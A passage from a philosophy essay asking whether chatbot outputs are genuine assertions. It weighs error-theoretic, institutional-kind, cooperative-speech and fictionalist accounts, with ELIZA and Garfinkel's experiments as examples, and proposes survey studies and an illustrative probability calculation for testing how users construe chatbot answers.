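That last claim is true only of a model's first step. Later layers adjust the representation to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves gets a different internal pattern from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that patterns can differ without meaning anything, since they are as open to interpretation as marks on paper. Even so, one of the contrasts they draw between the model and Sita no longer holds. Stone and Stojnić would object to an earlier step in the argument, since they think a word can carry its conventional meaning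 even if whoever produces it doesn't intend that meaning.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a chatbot's output might get its meaning from human writing, somewhat as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves meaning only because it leaves the text almost unchanged, and that a language model isn't sensitive to meaning at all. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but a very different interpretation. If that community's writing had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model would learn exactly the same things from both.

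Such a community is hard to imagine, though. People write "The museum closes at six" mostly when discussing museums and closing times. If the words meant something else, people would presumably write them on other occasions and alongside other sentences. The patterns of use come partly from the meanings, so we can't easily change one without changing the other.

To explain how chatbot outputs could be meaningless yet seem meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. Someone who knows that an ant made the trail may still find herself reading "A bat is stuck in the window". In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and think we give it to chatbot outputs too.

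This explains well why a chatbot's sentences seem meaningful, because people can't easily look at a sentence in their own language without reading it. It explains less well why users would be mistaken. Sita would readily agree that the trail means nothing, so she isn't mistaken about it. A user who insists that the chatbot's sentence means what it seems to mean isn't pretending in that way. Perhaps both have the same habit of reading meaning into sentences, but the user doesn't correct for it. Everyone knows that ants can't write, but few users know anything about language models that would make them take back their interpretation.

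Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how people learn things from meaningless text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer that a bat is a mammal that can fly. On their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. The user assumes it is the animal because that makes the answer relevant and more likely to teach her something. If she took it to mean the sports equipment, she wouldn't strictly be misunderstanding the chatbot, but she would end up with an obvious falsehood.

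Choosing the most useful interpretation explains how Ana gets a definite message, but not why the message is so often true. If she found "The museum closes at six" in an ant's trail, she could interpret it just as generously, but it would be true only by luck. The chatbot does better because most people who write about museums know something about them, and because developers train models to give correct answers. Many chatbots can also look up the museum's own page. They play the same role as the sailors' tables, and an error theorist who thinks that the outputs have meanings but aren't assertions can cite these facts too.

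In a footnote, Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask whether mistaking outputs for assertions would undermine our justification for believing them. They leave the question open, but the answer seems to depend on why a user believes the outputs. A user who learned of the mistake could go on believing them if she had treated them like Grice's photograph, but would need a new reason if she had treated them like his drawing.

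### Dollars without gold

Thomasson's *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003) explains why a country can't be wrong about what counts as its money in the way villagers can be wrong about mushrooms. Her argument is the best reply to the error theorist's first premise.

Gold is a natural kind. What makes something gold doesn't depend on what anyone accepts, so everyone could turn out to be wrong about it. A dollar bill belongs to an institutional kind, which exists only because a community accepts certain conditions for belonging to it. Thomasson's principle for such kinds is roughly this:

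*A thing belongs to kind K if and only if there are conditions C such that the community collectively accepts that whatever meets C is K, and the thing meets C.*

Suppose Americans accept a rule that any note of a certain pattern issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing is a dollar bill. They can't later discover that those notes were never dollar bills, because their acceptance of the rule makes the notes dollar bills, and there was no earlier fact for them to get wrong.

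Suppose assertion is an institutional kind, and English speakers accept the rule that anything that answers a straight question with a plain declarative sentence has asserted it. A philosopher who told them they had overlooked a further condition, such as an intention of Grice's kind, would be wrong in the same way as a tourist who told Americans that their dollars weren't money because no gold backed them.

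Thomasson limits this protection to conditions that the community accepts as sufficient. People who believe that only conscious beings can assert are stating a necessary condition, so they could be wrong. On her account, a community can also misunderstand its own institutions, as when people believe that God, rather than their own acceptance, makes someone king. She also limits the protection to the people whose acceptance sustains the kind. Chatbot users who adopted a rule that other English speakers rejected would be more like children trading with Monopoly money than a country with its own currency.

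### Recessions, cocktail parties and prime ministers

Thomasson's argument also depends on what sort of social kind assertion is. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, Khalidi (2015) sorts examples by two questions.

| Examples | Does the kind exist only if people have attitudes towards it? | Must someone regard a particular case as an instance? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
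| Prime minister, permanent resident | Yes | Yes |

A country can be in recession without anyone knowing it, or even having the idea of a recession. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Thomasson herself uses recessions as an example of a social kind that people can be ignorant about.

If assertion is like this, a whole community could be wrong about what assertion requires and which utterances qualify. The comparison is somewhat plausible, because people presumably told one another where to find water long before anyone had a concept of telling, and small children seem to state things before they can think about stating. A speaker-state account fits this picture best, because a speaker can have the necessary intentions without anyone classifying what she does.

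Franda argues in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* that even recession and racism don't have boundaries independent of our thought. Someone does have to decide how far output must fall, and for how long, before a slump counts as a recession. But once economists have decided, the public can still fail to notice that the economy is in one.

With money and war, people need some shared idea of the kind, but they can be wrong about particular cases. A ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor is still a ten-dollar bill, even if nobody ever uses it or thinks about it. Searle imagined a cocktail party in Paris that got out of hand and caused more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. He insisted it would still be a party, not a war, because part of being a war is being thought to be one. Khalidi replies that the guests could all be mistaken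 in calling it a cocktail party, since it might really have been a brawl. Likewise, a border skirmish might drag on until it became a war, even if neither country thought of it as one.

Khalidi argues that these kinds depend partly on what happens in the world, as well as on what people accept. For example, nobody could use coins made of ice in a hot country. On a practice account, assertion seems to be a kind of this sort. It requires a community with shared norms, but whether those norms apply to a parrot doesn't depend on whether a visitor thinks they do.

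By contrast, nobody is a prime minister unless the relevant authorities have treated her as one. Even if immigration officials wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record, their decision usually still determines whether she is a permanent resident. An uptake account on which the hearer's recognition is sufficient would give Ana similar power, so her verdict would stand despite her false beliefs about the chatbot. But immigration officials get this power from the law, and it is unclear where Ana would get it.

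### Forged notes

Suppose a forger makes fake dollar bills so good that every shopkeeper in the country accepts them. The shopkeepers are all wrong about where the notes came from, even though they know what makes something a dollar bill.

Thomasson's argument rules out only error about the conditions. If Americans accept that whatever the Bureau issues in a certain pattern is a dollar bill, then any note that meets this condition is one. It doesn't follow that the note in a shopkeeper's hand came from the Bureau. She makes a similar point about a story by James Nelson, in which pencils turn out to be devices that aliens use to monitor us. She argues that the people in the story are wrong about which things are pencils, though the story seems to show that everyone could be wrong about what a pencil is. The objects they call pencils are monitoring devices that only seem to write.

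Users could therefore be infallible about what assertion requires and still be mistaken about chatbots. How much room they have for error depends on what they accept as sufficient:

- If a plain answer to a straight question is enough, users can see on the screen whether a chatbot has given one, and few will get it wrong.
- If the answer must also come from something that means to inform them, nearly all of them could be wrong, just as the shopkeepers were.

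Thomasson notes in a footnote that people seldom formulate the conditions for being money, and may simply treat certain things as money. She thinks her argument still works if it is put in terms of such practices. A society that treats cowry shells as money can't be wrong in the way people were when they treated whales as fish. If treating chatbot answers as assertions is like treating cowries as money, the practice itself may make them assertions, with no separate condition for users to misjudge.

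We can test whether users are mistaken by asking what they would do if they learned the facts. Shopkeepers who found out that banknotes were forged would refuse them and feel cheated, whereas traders who learned that cowries were only the shells of sea snails would carry on trading with them. Researchers could give users an accurate account of how a chatbot produces its answers, then see whether they still treated those answers as claims. Users who said they had been fooled would have been misapplying their own standard for what counts as a claim. Users who understood the account and still treated the answers as claims might have a standard that chatbots already meet, although some might just be too attached to a habit to give it up.

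### Or are the philosophers mistaken?

The explanation would need careful wording, because telling users that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" would invite them to change their minds. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the step from "it is X" to "it is just X" a fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't make it worthless. They also object to inferring from a chatbot's strange mistakes that it has no mind. Aliens with perfect recall could use the same reasoning to conclude that people have no minds, because people can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

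These are fair warnings about the error theorist's second premise, that chatbots fail the condition for assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, say that because training teaches models to predict fragments of text, any beliefs they have must be about fragments. That needs more argument, since a system might become good at predicting text about museums partly by representing facts about museums. But showing that this inference is bad doesn't show that chatbots meet the condition.

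In their earlier book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that the mistake is in our theories. They say encounters with AI show that theories of meaning are too centred on humans. Williams and Bayne quote them as also calling theories of assertion "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". Philosophers had only human examples to study, so they may have built incidental features of human conversation into their definitions. Cappelen and Dever predict that theorists who set those features aside will find a notion of asserting or saying that fits machine-learning systems.

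Their work on names suggests how this might go. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to him without knowing anything true about him because her use of the name goes back to him through the website and earlier speakers. Cappelen and Dever keep the causal history but drop any requirement about what the speaker has in mind. They propose that a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant source of a body of information the system received in training.

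Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned about the name, a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to the simple proposal, but a version that also accounted for where the information in the current conversation came from might avoid it.

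Assertion would need a comparable theory, but Williams and Bayne point out that Cappelen and Dever don't supply one. Cappelen and Dever would have to state the revised theory and show that it does better than existing theories by standards both sides accept. Williams and Bayne aren't convinced that current theories are too human-centred, and they doubt that the best theory will count today's chatbots as full asserters.

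It is also unclear how many human features we can drop from the definition of assertion. If we drop intentions and interests, chatbots may qualify, but if we drop much more, thermometers will too. We could avoid adjusting the definition to suit either side by testing each condition on people alone. Lackey's creationist teacher asserts something she doesn't believe, so belief isn't necessary. The clerk on her last day before emigrating casts similar doubt on the idea that an asserter must have something to lose. But each of these speakers lacks one typical feature of asserters while having most of the others. A chatbot may lack several at once, and we can't tell from the human cases whether it could still assert.

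### Closing the tab

Users and philosophers might both be right if they mean different things by "assertion". In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) uses the word for an epistemic kind, a type of speech defined by how it passes on knowledge. Almotahari accepts that people also use it more loosely for any broadly declarative utterance, and sees no more wrong with this than with grouping tomatoes with vegetables in the kitchen. Users who say that a chatbot asserted the closing time may therefore be correct in the looser sense.

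In the strict sense, Almotahari argues, they would be wrong:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
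5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari supports the second step with an observation about manners. If a visitor asks the clerk for directions and walks off while she is mid-sentence, he owes her an apology or an explanation, because he failed to do his part in a joint activity while she was doing hers. If Ana closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering, she owes it nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for her, since she would otherwise owe it the same respect.

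But Ana may owe the chatbot nothing simply because she can't hurt it. Almotahari suggests this explanation too, and thinks that a state that created no obligation wouldn't be enough like respect to matter. That seems doubtful for knowledge. Ana learns the closing time because the answer is correct and fits her question, and a chatbot might be reliably disposed to give such answers without being something that anyone can wrong. The argument is about models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but greater accuracy in later models wouldn't refute it, because it depends on whether the models are vulnerable in the right way.

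The argument also relies on ordinary opinion. Almotahari appeals to a widely shared understanding that there is nothing wrong with closing the tab, so people have to be right about what they owe chatbots even if they are wrong about what chatbots do. Some people have told Almotahari that they feel pressure to be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to players who dislike harming a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real. If a survey found that most users sincerely thought it rude to close the tab, Almotahari would have to explain that widespread mistake too.

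Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Travellers seem to learn the gate in the same way from both, but Almotahari denies that they do. If travellers found out that the employee didn't care whether they reached the right gate, they would lose some of their reason to believe her. The computer doesn't care to begin with, and they learn from it as they might from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call. An error theorist can also use this to explain how people learn so much from something that asserts nothing.

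The strict sense of assertion excludes some people as well as machines. Almotahari holds that very young children pass on knowledge without being cooperative speakers in the required way, so a toddler who announces that the museum is shut may not be asserting it. Most people would probably say that she had told them, and Almotahari could agree without changing the theory. Almotahari could just as easily accept survey results about what chatbots "say" or "claim". To test whether users make the mistake that Almotahari's argument implies, researchers would have to ask them whether they believe a chatbot's answers because they think it cares about getting things right for them.

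## Are users only playing along?

An error theorist assumes that people who say a chatbot told them something believe that it did. But people who have just seen a play may say that the clerk told the visitor when the museum closes, and nobody thinks they are mistaken, because they are talking about what happened in the play. Fictionalism about chatbots is the view that chatbots assert things only within a game of make-believe that users take part in. If fictionalism is right, chatbots don't really assert anything, but users who say that a chatbot told them something aren't mistaken either.

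### The secretary who asked for privacy

The dispute goes back to ELIZA, which many regard as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines.

ELIZA followed scripts, the most famous of which imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and put some of the user's words into a prepared reply. When someone wrote "I am unhappy", it asked whether coming there would help them not to be unhappy. A therapist was a clever choice because therapists can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum's example of a patient who mentions a long boat ride. If the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason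 for asking.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks Weizenbaum's secretary was making believe when she talked to ELIZA. If she had taken the program for an artificial person, she would presumably have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. We might also expect her to have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. He admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he wasn't there to see it.

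The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, had a different explanation. In any conversation, people work hard to interpret each remark as a competent response to the one before, and ELIZA depended on this habit. On Garfinkel's view, the secretary was doing what she did whenever she talked to anyone, so we don't have to suppose that she was deluded or pretending.

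We can't tell from her request for privacy who was right, because people also want to be alone when they write in a diary, and few of them think the diary is listening.

### A counsellor who answered at random

Garfinkel had studied this habit long before he came across ELIZA. In the late 1950s, he told participants that they were helping to explore alternatives to psychotherapy. Each participant used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and commented on each answer before asking the next question. The participants did not know that the answers were random.

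Participants still treated the replies as real answers. Eisenmann and colleagues report that they often said they knew at a glance what the counsellor meant. When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he had "in mind". Suppose a student asks whether he should change his course and is told "no". He then asks whether he should stay to please his father, and is told "no" again. He might conclude that the counsellor wants him to stay, but for a better reason.

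Suppose the student asks whether his father would be upset, hears "yes", and takes the counsellor to be claiming that his father would be upset. If a hearer's interpretation were enough to make an answer an assertion, the counsellor would have asserted this. Had the random choice gone the other way, the counsellor would have asserted the opposite, although he knew nothing about the father.

The counsellor arguably still asserted something. He said "yes" to a sincere question, knowing that the student would take it as a considered answer, and the student could fairly complain afterwards. But this argument depends on what the counsellor knew and did. If a machine had chosen and played the answers with nobody involved, the student could have found just as much meaning in them, but the case for assertion would be much weaker.

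Garfinkel thought that meaning comes from the work people do in a conversation, so he would not have called the participants deluded. But he also thought that conversation depends on "trust conditions", in which each person assumes that the others are following the same rules and are assuming the same about everyone else. The participants wrongly assumed this about the counsellor.

The experiment also made their mistake easy to keep up. In *EP 2.3*, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) argues that the illusion survived because the counsellor could say only two things. He thinks that random replies from a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy with a slightly larger stock of answers, would soon have broken it. A modern chatbot can write almost anything and still make sense for pages, so the reader's charity can't be the whole explanation. When Ana asks about opening hours and reads "The museum closes at six",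 she has to interpret very little.

### Deluded or pretending?

Mallory's argument for fictionalism runs roughly as follows:

1. Chatbot outputs have no literal meaning.
2. People treat them as meaningful.
3. So either people are deluded, perhaps on an unprecedented scale, or they are making believe.
4. Other things being equal, make-believe is the more plausible explanation.
5. So the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe.

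Mallory supports the first step with three kinds of theory, which trace a word's meaning to its causal links with the world, to the speaker's intentions, or to conventions the speaker follows. He thinks current chatbots fall short on all three. Stone and Stojnić reject the first step.

But a fictionalist about assertion doesn't need the first step. An actor's line has its ordinary English meaning, but the actor asserts it only within the play. So someone could agree with Stone and Stojnić that Ana's chatbot produced a meaningful sentence, and add that its claim that the museum closes at six was only make-believe.

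The third step is harder to defend because it leaves out other possibilities. Users might be following the conversational habits Garfinkel described without believing or imagining anything in particular about the machine. They might be reading the output the way they read a fuel gauge. If the first step is false, they might be right that the outputs are meaningful.

"Deluded" also makes the alternative to make-believe sound worse than it is. Mallory gives good reasons to doubt that the secretary thought she had met a new form of life. But Ana could wrongly believe that a chatbot had claimed something without believing that it was alive. That smaller mistake wouldn't make her worry about switching the chatbot off, so her lack of worry is no evidence that she is pretending.

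### Asking a calculator a question

Mallory takes his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. For Walton, a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game should imagine. When children pretend the carpet is lava, the edge of the carpet determines where the lava ends. A prop needs no intention behind it. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, and thinks we could enjoy it much as we enjoy any other story.

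Children care about the carpet only because of the game. In prop-oriented make-believe, by contrast, people use a game to learn or say something about the prop or the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants us to imagine Italy as a boot so that we know where the town is.

Mallory thinks we use a pocket calculator in this way. When someone types 1 + 1, the calculator displays a mark shaped like a 2. It doesn't know what numerals are, but we imagine that we asked it a question and the mark is its answer. We can learn arithmetic from this game because the marks reliably match the results we would get by working correctly on paper. The same marks can mean something else in another game, as when a child turns 0.7734 upside down and reads it as "hello".

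Chatbots would work similarly. Ana imagines that the chatbot is telling her the museum's closing time, and she learns the real closing time if the chatbot's training or sources connect what it writes with the facts. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but nothing connects its letters with museum opening hours. If Ana then tells Ben "The chatbot says it closes at six", her report is literally false on Mallory's view, but Ben understands what she is telling him about the museum.

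Using a calculator probably doesn't take any imagination. We could treat the display as a reliable sign of the sum, just as we treat a fuel gauge as a sign of how much petrol is left, without imagining that anyone has answered us. The philosopher Ernest Sosa writes that calculators answer our questions, and Mallory interprets this as a remark made within a game of make-believe. But Sosa may only be using "answer" in a broad sense. Mallory notes that Sosa explains what we learn from people's testimony as a kind of knowledge from instruments, whereas Mallory explains our dealings with some instruments as pretended conversations.

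Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats chatbots and calculators alike. They think language models are closer than calculators to being speakers "not just in appearance, but in substance". Mallory anticipated this objection. He compares chatbots to characters in recent video games, which have richer motives and more expressive faces than Pac-Man but aren't any more real. In his view, better technology has likewise made chatbots more convincing characters without making them real speakers.

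He can also accept that a language model is very different inside from a calculator. He distinguishes what a system represents internally from whether its words mean anything, since a parrot's brain may represent things even if its speech has no content. He also limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later ones might have intentions and follow conventions. His reply is good if an utterance either is an assertion or isn't, because two very different machines can both fail to make assertions. But if Williams and Bayne are right that the ability to assert comes in degrees, a theory that only classes both machines as non-asserters leaves out an important difference between them.

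Mallory compares using a chatbot to using a scientific model, which some philosophers treat as make-believe too. Williams and Bayne also object that if all scientific theories are fictions in this sense, it is unclear what is special about saying that chatbots assert only in a fiction.

### How would someone playing along behave?

Users can't settle what is inside a chatbot, but Mallory also makes a claim about users. He says that a good theory must fit how people actually engage with chatbots, and that delusion is not the norm. This implies that most users who treat chatbots as speakers only imagine that they are speakers, so data on how users construe chatbots can count against his claim.

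Some of the best evidence for make-believe comes from Sherry Turkle's 1984 book *The Second Self*, which Wardrip-Fruin discusses. Turkle found that some people tried to trick ELIZA into talking nonsense, but many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. This second group was protecting an illusion that they had already seen through. Amanda Guinzburg, by contrast, asked ChatGPT whether it was actually reading her essays, which would be a strange question from someone who only wanted to keep a game going.

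If users are making believe, we would expect many of them to say so when asked, and some do. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user of a chatbot that imitated someone who had died, who said "I just wanted to pretend it was really him", and a woman who compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels. But these are a few selected users, and they were talking about whether their companion was a real person. Someone who pretends that a chatbot is her boyfriend may still take what it says about train times seriously.

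Other users don't sound as if they are pretending. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than that. In the written answers, published as *From the 2026 survey* (2026), one person wrote that they trusted AI "because he's completely aware of who I am". That is hard to read as pretence, although children playing with dolls don't keep announcing that they are pretending either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking increase in how often people attribute mental states to AI. If these people mean what they say, fictionalism may fit fewer users than it once did.

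How people use chatbots' answers is a different kind of evidence. Users act on what chatbots tell them, while audiences don't usually act on an actor's lines. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) lists topics on which people in the same survey had turned to their chatbots, including health and lifestyle (67%), finances (41%), and whom or what to vote for (11%). This would count against the view that chatbots are pure entertainment, but not against prop-oriented make-believe, because people also act on what calculators display.

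But someone who uses a chatbot as a prop should trust it because the software is reliable, not because the character is charming. Researchers could give people two chatbots with the same record of accuracy, one warm and one curt, and see which they believed more. Tom Roberts, a fictionalist at the University of Exeter, worries that friendly characters will persuade people of things that are false, according to the university's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*. If charm does make chatbots more persuasive, users are not simply treating them as instruments. This wouldn't prove that users had stopped making believe, though, since novels also change readers' opinions about the real world.

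People should also react differently to falsehoods in fiction, from instruments and in assertions. A reader doesn't complain that Sherlock Holmes never lived in Baker Street, and someone whose calculator gives a wrong sum assumes that it is broken. Neither reaction is much like reproach, but some WildChat users reproached ChatGPT for its mistakes. Erdal also mentions an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, said that ChatGPT's wrong answers had made her fail tests and that she yelled at it. A fictionalist could say that the yelling was part of the game, and people also shout at things that assert nothing, such as golf balls. To find out, we would have to ask her later, when she was calm, whether she thought that ChatGPT had told her something false or had only malfunctioned.

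### Pretending without noticing

A fictionalist therefore has a reply to almost every result. He can say that users who rely on a chatbot are using a prop, that users who reproach it are playing, and that users who deny pretending haven't noticed that they are. Mallory seems to need this last reply, because he holds that nobody can use a calculator successfully without make-believe, and most people who use calculators don't think they are pretending. If no possible answer or behaviour could count against fictionalism, we would learn very little about users from it.

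Mallory does let a denial count in one case. Someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, believing it is human, would presumably deny that it was a game, and Mallory says they would be right. He distinguishes believing from make-believing by a person's other attitudes and behavior. This suggests a test that would work even for people who don't notice they are pretending.

Children pretending that a carpet is lava will run across it if a fire alarm goes off, because they know it is carpet and act on that knowledge when something serious depends on it. Researchers could ask users whether the chatbot really claimed that the museum closes at six, and tell them to answer as they would under oath. They could then explain how the chatbot works, as in the test for an error theory, and ask again.

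| What users are doing | Answer before the explanation | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mistake about chatbots | Yes | No |
| Making believe | No | No |
| Applying a standard that they think chatbots meet | Yes | Yes |

If most users understood the explanation and said "yes" both times, that would be strong evidence against the claim that make-believe is the norm. Fictionalists could still insist that these users were pretending without knowing it, but they would have to say what difference the pretence made. Answering "no" both times would be weaker evidence for fictionalism, because someone who treats the chatbot like a fuel gauge would give the same answers. Others might have no settled answer, as we would expect if Garfinkel was right that they were only following a habit.

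Researchers would first have to check that participants understood the question. If a participant says under oath that the actor claimed the museum closes at six, the participant is probably still talking about the play.

Surveys would also have to ask about particular sentences, because a user can move in and out of a fiction within one conversation. Voinea and colleagues discuss Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT to play a boyfriend called Leo. The chatbot added to the fiction that Leo had two other lovers. If Ayrin asked Leo when a museum closed, though, she would probably want the real closing time. Sorting people by the product they use wouldn't be enough either. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) studied devoted users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, and found that chatbots often shift between assistant and companion, whatever their makers intended.

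Ayrin helped create Leo, but that doesn't show he is only a fiction. In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the user and the model simulate a character together, and that this character can have a mind of its own. If they are right, Ayrin could be playing a game with something that has real beliefs and intentions.

### Should users pretend?

Some fictionalists are more interested in what users should do than in what they actually do. Anthony Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents aren't truly accountable for what they do, but are accountable according to a useful fiction. He wants developers to make clear to users that an agent is a fictional individual. Schlangen similarly suggests that people think of a chatbot as improvised theatre.

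A survey can't refute this advice by finding that nobody follows it. If a hospital found that few visitors washed their hands, it would have a reason to put up more signs. Similarly, if most users sincerely believed that chatbots make claims, Fisher would have more reason to ask developers to explain the fiction.

Surveys could show whether the advice is workable. Voinea and colleagues mention a notice on the companion service Character.AI that says "everything Characters say is made up". That notice suits romantic companions well enough, but a museum couldn't put it on its chatbot and expect visitors to rely on the opening hours. The museum would have to tell visitors to treat the chatbot as a prop that is usually accurate. Researchers could test whether visitors understood this any better than a plain warning about mistakes.

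Developers may also be making the fiction harder to maintain. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction because they remember earlier conversations, comment on the user's real life and appear in windows that look just like those for messaging friends. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that fictionalism offers some insight into how people interact with chatbots but does not resolve the ethical concerns, including emotional dependence and exploitation. Users who know they are playing along can still become dependent on a chatbot, as people can with games.

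If the advice caught on, later surveys would find more users making believe. That would show that users had changed, not that earlier users had been pretending.

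## How far should survey results move the answer?

Suppose researchers ruled out pretence and found that most users sincerely take a chatbot's answers as claims. This would strongly support the view that chatbots make assertions on an uptake account, but would support it very little on a speaker-state account. Someone who isn't sure which account is right can still work out how much the finding should change her view.

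### A weighted average

Let A be the proposition that a particular output, such as Ana's answer about the museum, is an assertion. For each account, she multiplies her confidence that it is right by the chance of A if it is, then adds up the results:

P(A) = P(uptake) × P(A given uptake) + P(practice) × P(A given practice) + P(speaker-state) × P(A given speaker-state)

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

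| Account | Confidence in the account | Chance of assertion before the survey | Chance after a strongly favourable survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Practice | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Speaker-state | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the survey, the total is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.34

and afterwards it is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.51

The chance on the practice account rises only to 0.6 because users are one side of the practice. The chance on the speaker-state account stays the same because, in this example, users' opinions are not evidence of what the chatbot intends. With these levels of confidence, even a survey that made A certain on the other two accounts could raise the total only to 0.68 (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.08).

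The starting chance must also equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a favourable survey would raise the chance on the uptake account from 0.5 to 0.95. An unfavourable one would then have to lower it, and if the two results are equally likely, it would have to lower it to 0.05. Someone who is already 90% sure that the survey will be favourable can't consistently start at 0.5, because the favourable result alone adds 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the average. She should start at 0.855 or higher, and a favourable survey would then move her less.

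In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) use a similar average to estimate whether systems are conscious. They calculate the probability that a system is conscious under each of 13 theories and informal perspectives, then weight the results by how plausible experts find each perspective. They urge caution about the final probabilities because these depend partly on a starting probability of one in six, and they put more trust in the direction and strength of the evidence. The same caution applies to the figures of 0.34 and 0.51.

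Shiller and colleagues treat consciousness as either present or absent, but suggest that people who think it comes in degrees could read the result as an expected amount. Williams and Bayne could read the figures for assertion the same way. The sum also assumes that exactly one of the three accounts is right. But Searle's theory combines an intention with a rule, so a fuller model would need separate entries for mixed theories.

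### Changing one's mind about the accounts

A survey might also change her confidence in the accounts themselves. If it moved the three figures to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total would be

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.585

or about 0.59. By Bayes's rule, that shift is justified only if the results were twice as likely on the uptake account as on the speaker-state account, with the practice account in between (a ratio of 6 to 4 to 3). This isn't a demanding standard. On the scale that Shiller and colleagues use, a ratio of 1.5 is weak support and a ratio of 3 is moderate.

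Finding only that users call a chatbot's answers "claims" may not meet even this standard, because users who think chatbots have intentions would call them claims on either account. It would be more telling if people called a program's answer a claim while agreeing that the program had no aims.

To draw a conclusion about the accounts from survey results, we have to assume that they are competing descriptions of the ordinary concept. Ordinary judgements can't refute a philosopher who, like Almotahari, uses "assertion" for something narrower. Even if the accounts do describe the ordinary concept, some philosophers would draw a conclusion only about words or concepts, while others would draw one about the thing itself, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy*. A conclusion about assertion itself is reasonable if competent use of the concept reflects what makes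 something an assertion, but not if assertion is a natural kind like gold.

People also have to share the concept. In a 2004 experiment described by Sytsma and colleagues, Machery and others told participants a story in which Gödel stole the proof that made him famous. They then asked whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if all he has heard is that Gödel discovered the proof. Of 31 Western participants, 56.5% chose the thief, compared with 31.5% of 41 East Asian participants. Direct replications have had mixed results, although the difference reappeared when researchers asked a clearer question. If people were divided like this about what counts as a claim, an average of their answers might not match anyone's concept.

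Users' judgements also must not depend too much on how the question is framed. In a 2007 experiment with 41 people, Nichols and Knobe asked some participants whether anyone could be fully morally responsible in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and 86% said no. Others read about a man in that universe who murders his family, and only 28% denied that he was fully morally responsible. Users might likewise give opposite answers to "Can chatbots make claims?" and "Did this chatbot claim that the museum closes at six?"

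### Sixteen versions of Ana's question

To find out what people's judgements depend on, researchers could write a story in which Ana asks a program when the museum closes and reads "The museum closes at six." They would vary four things independently:

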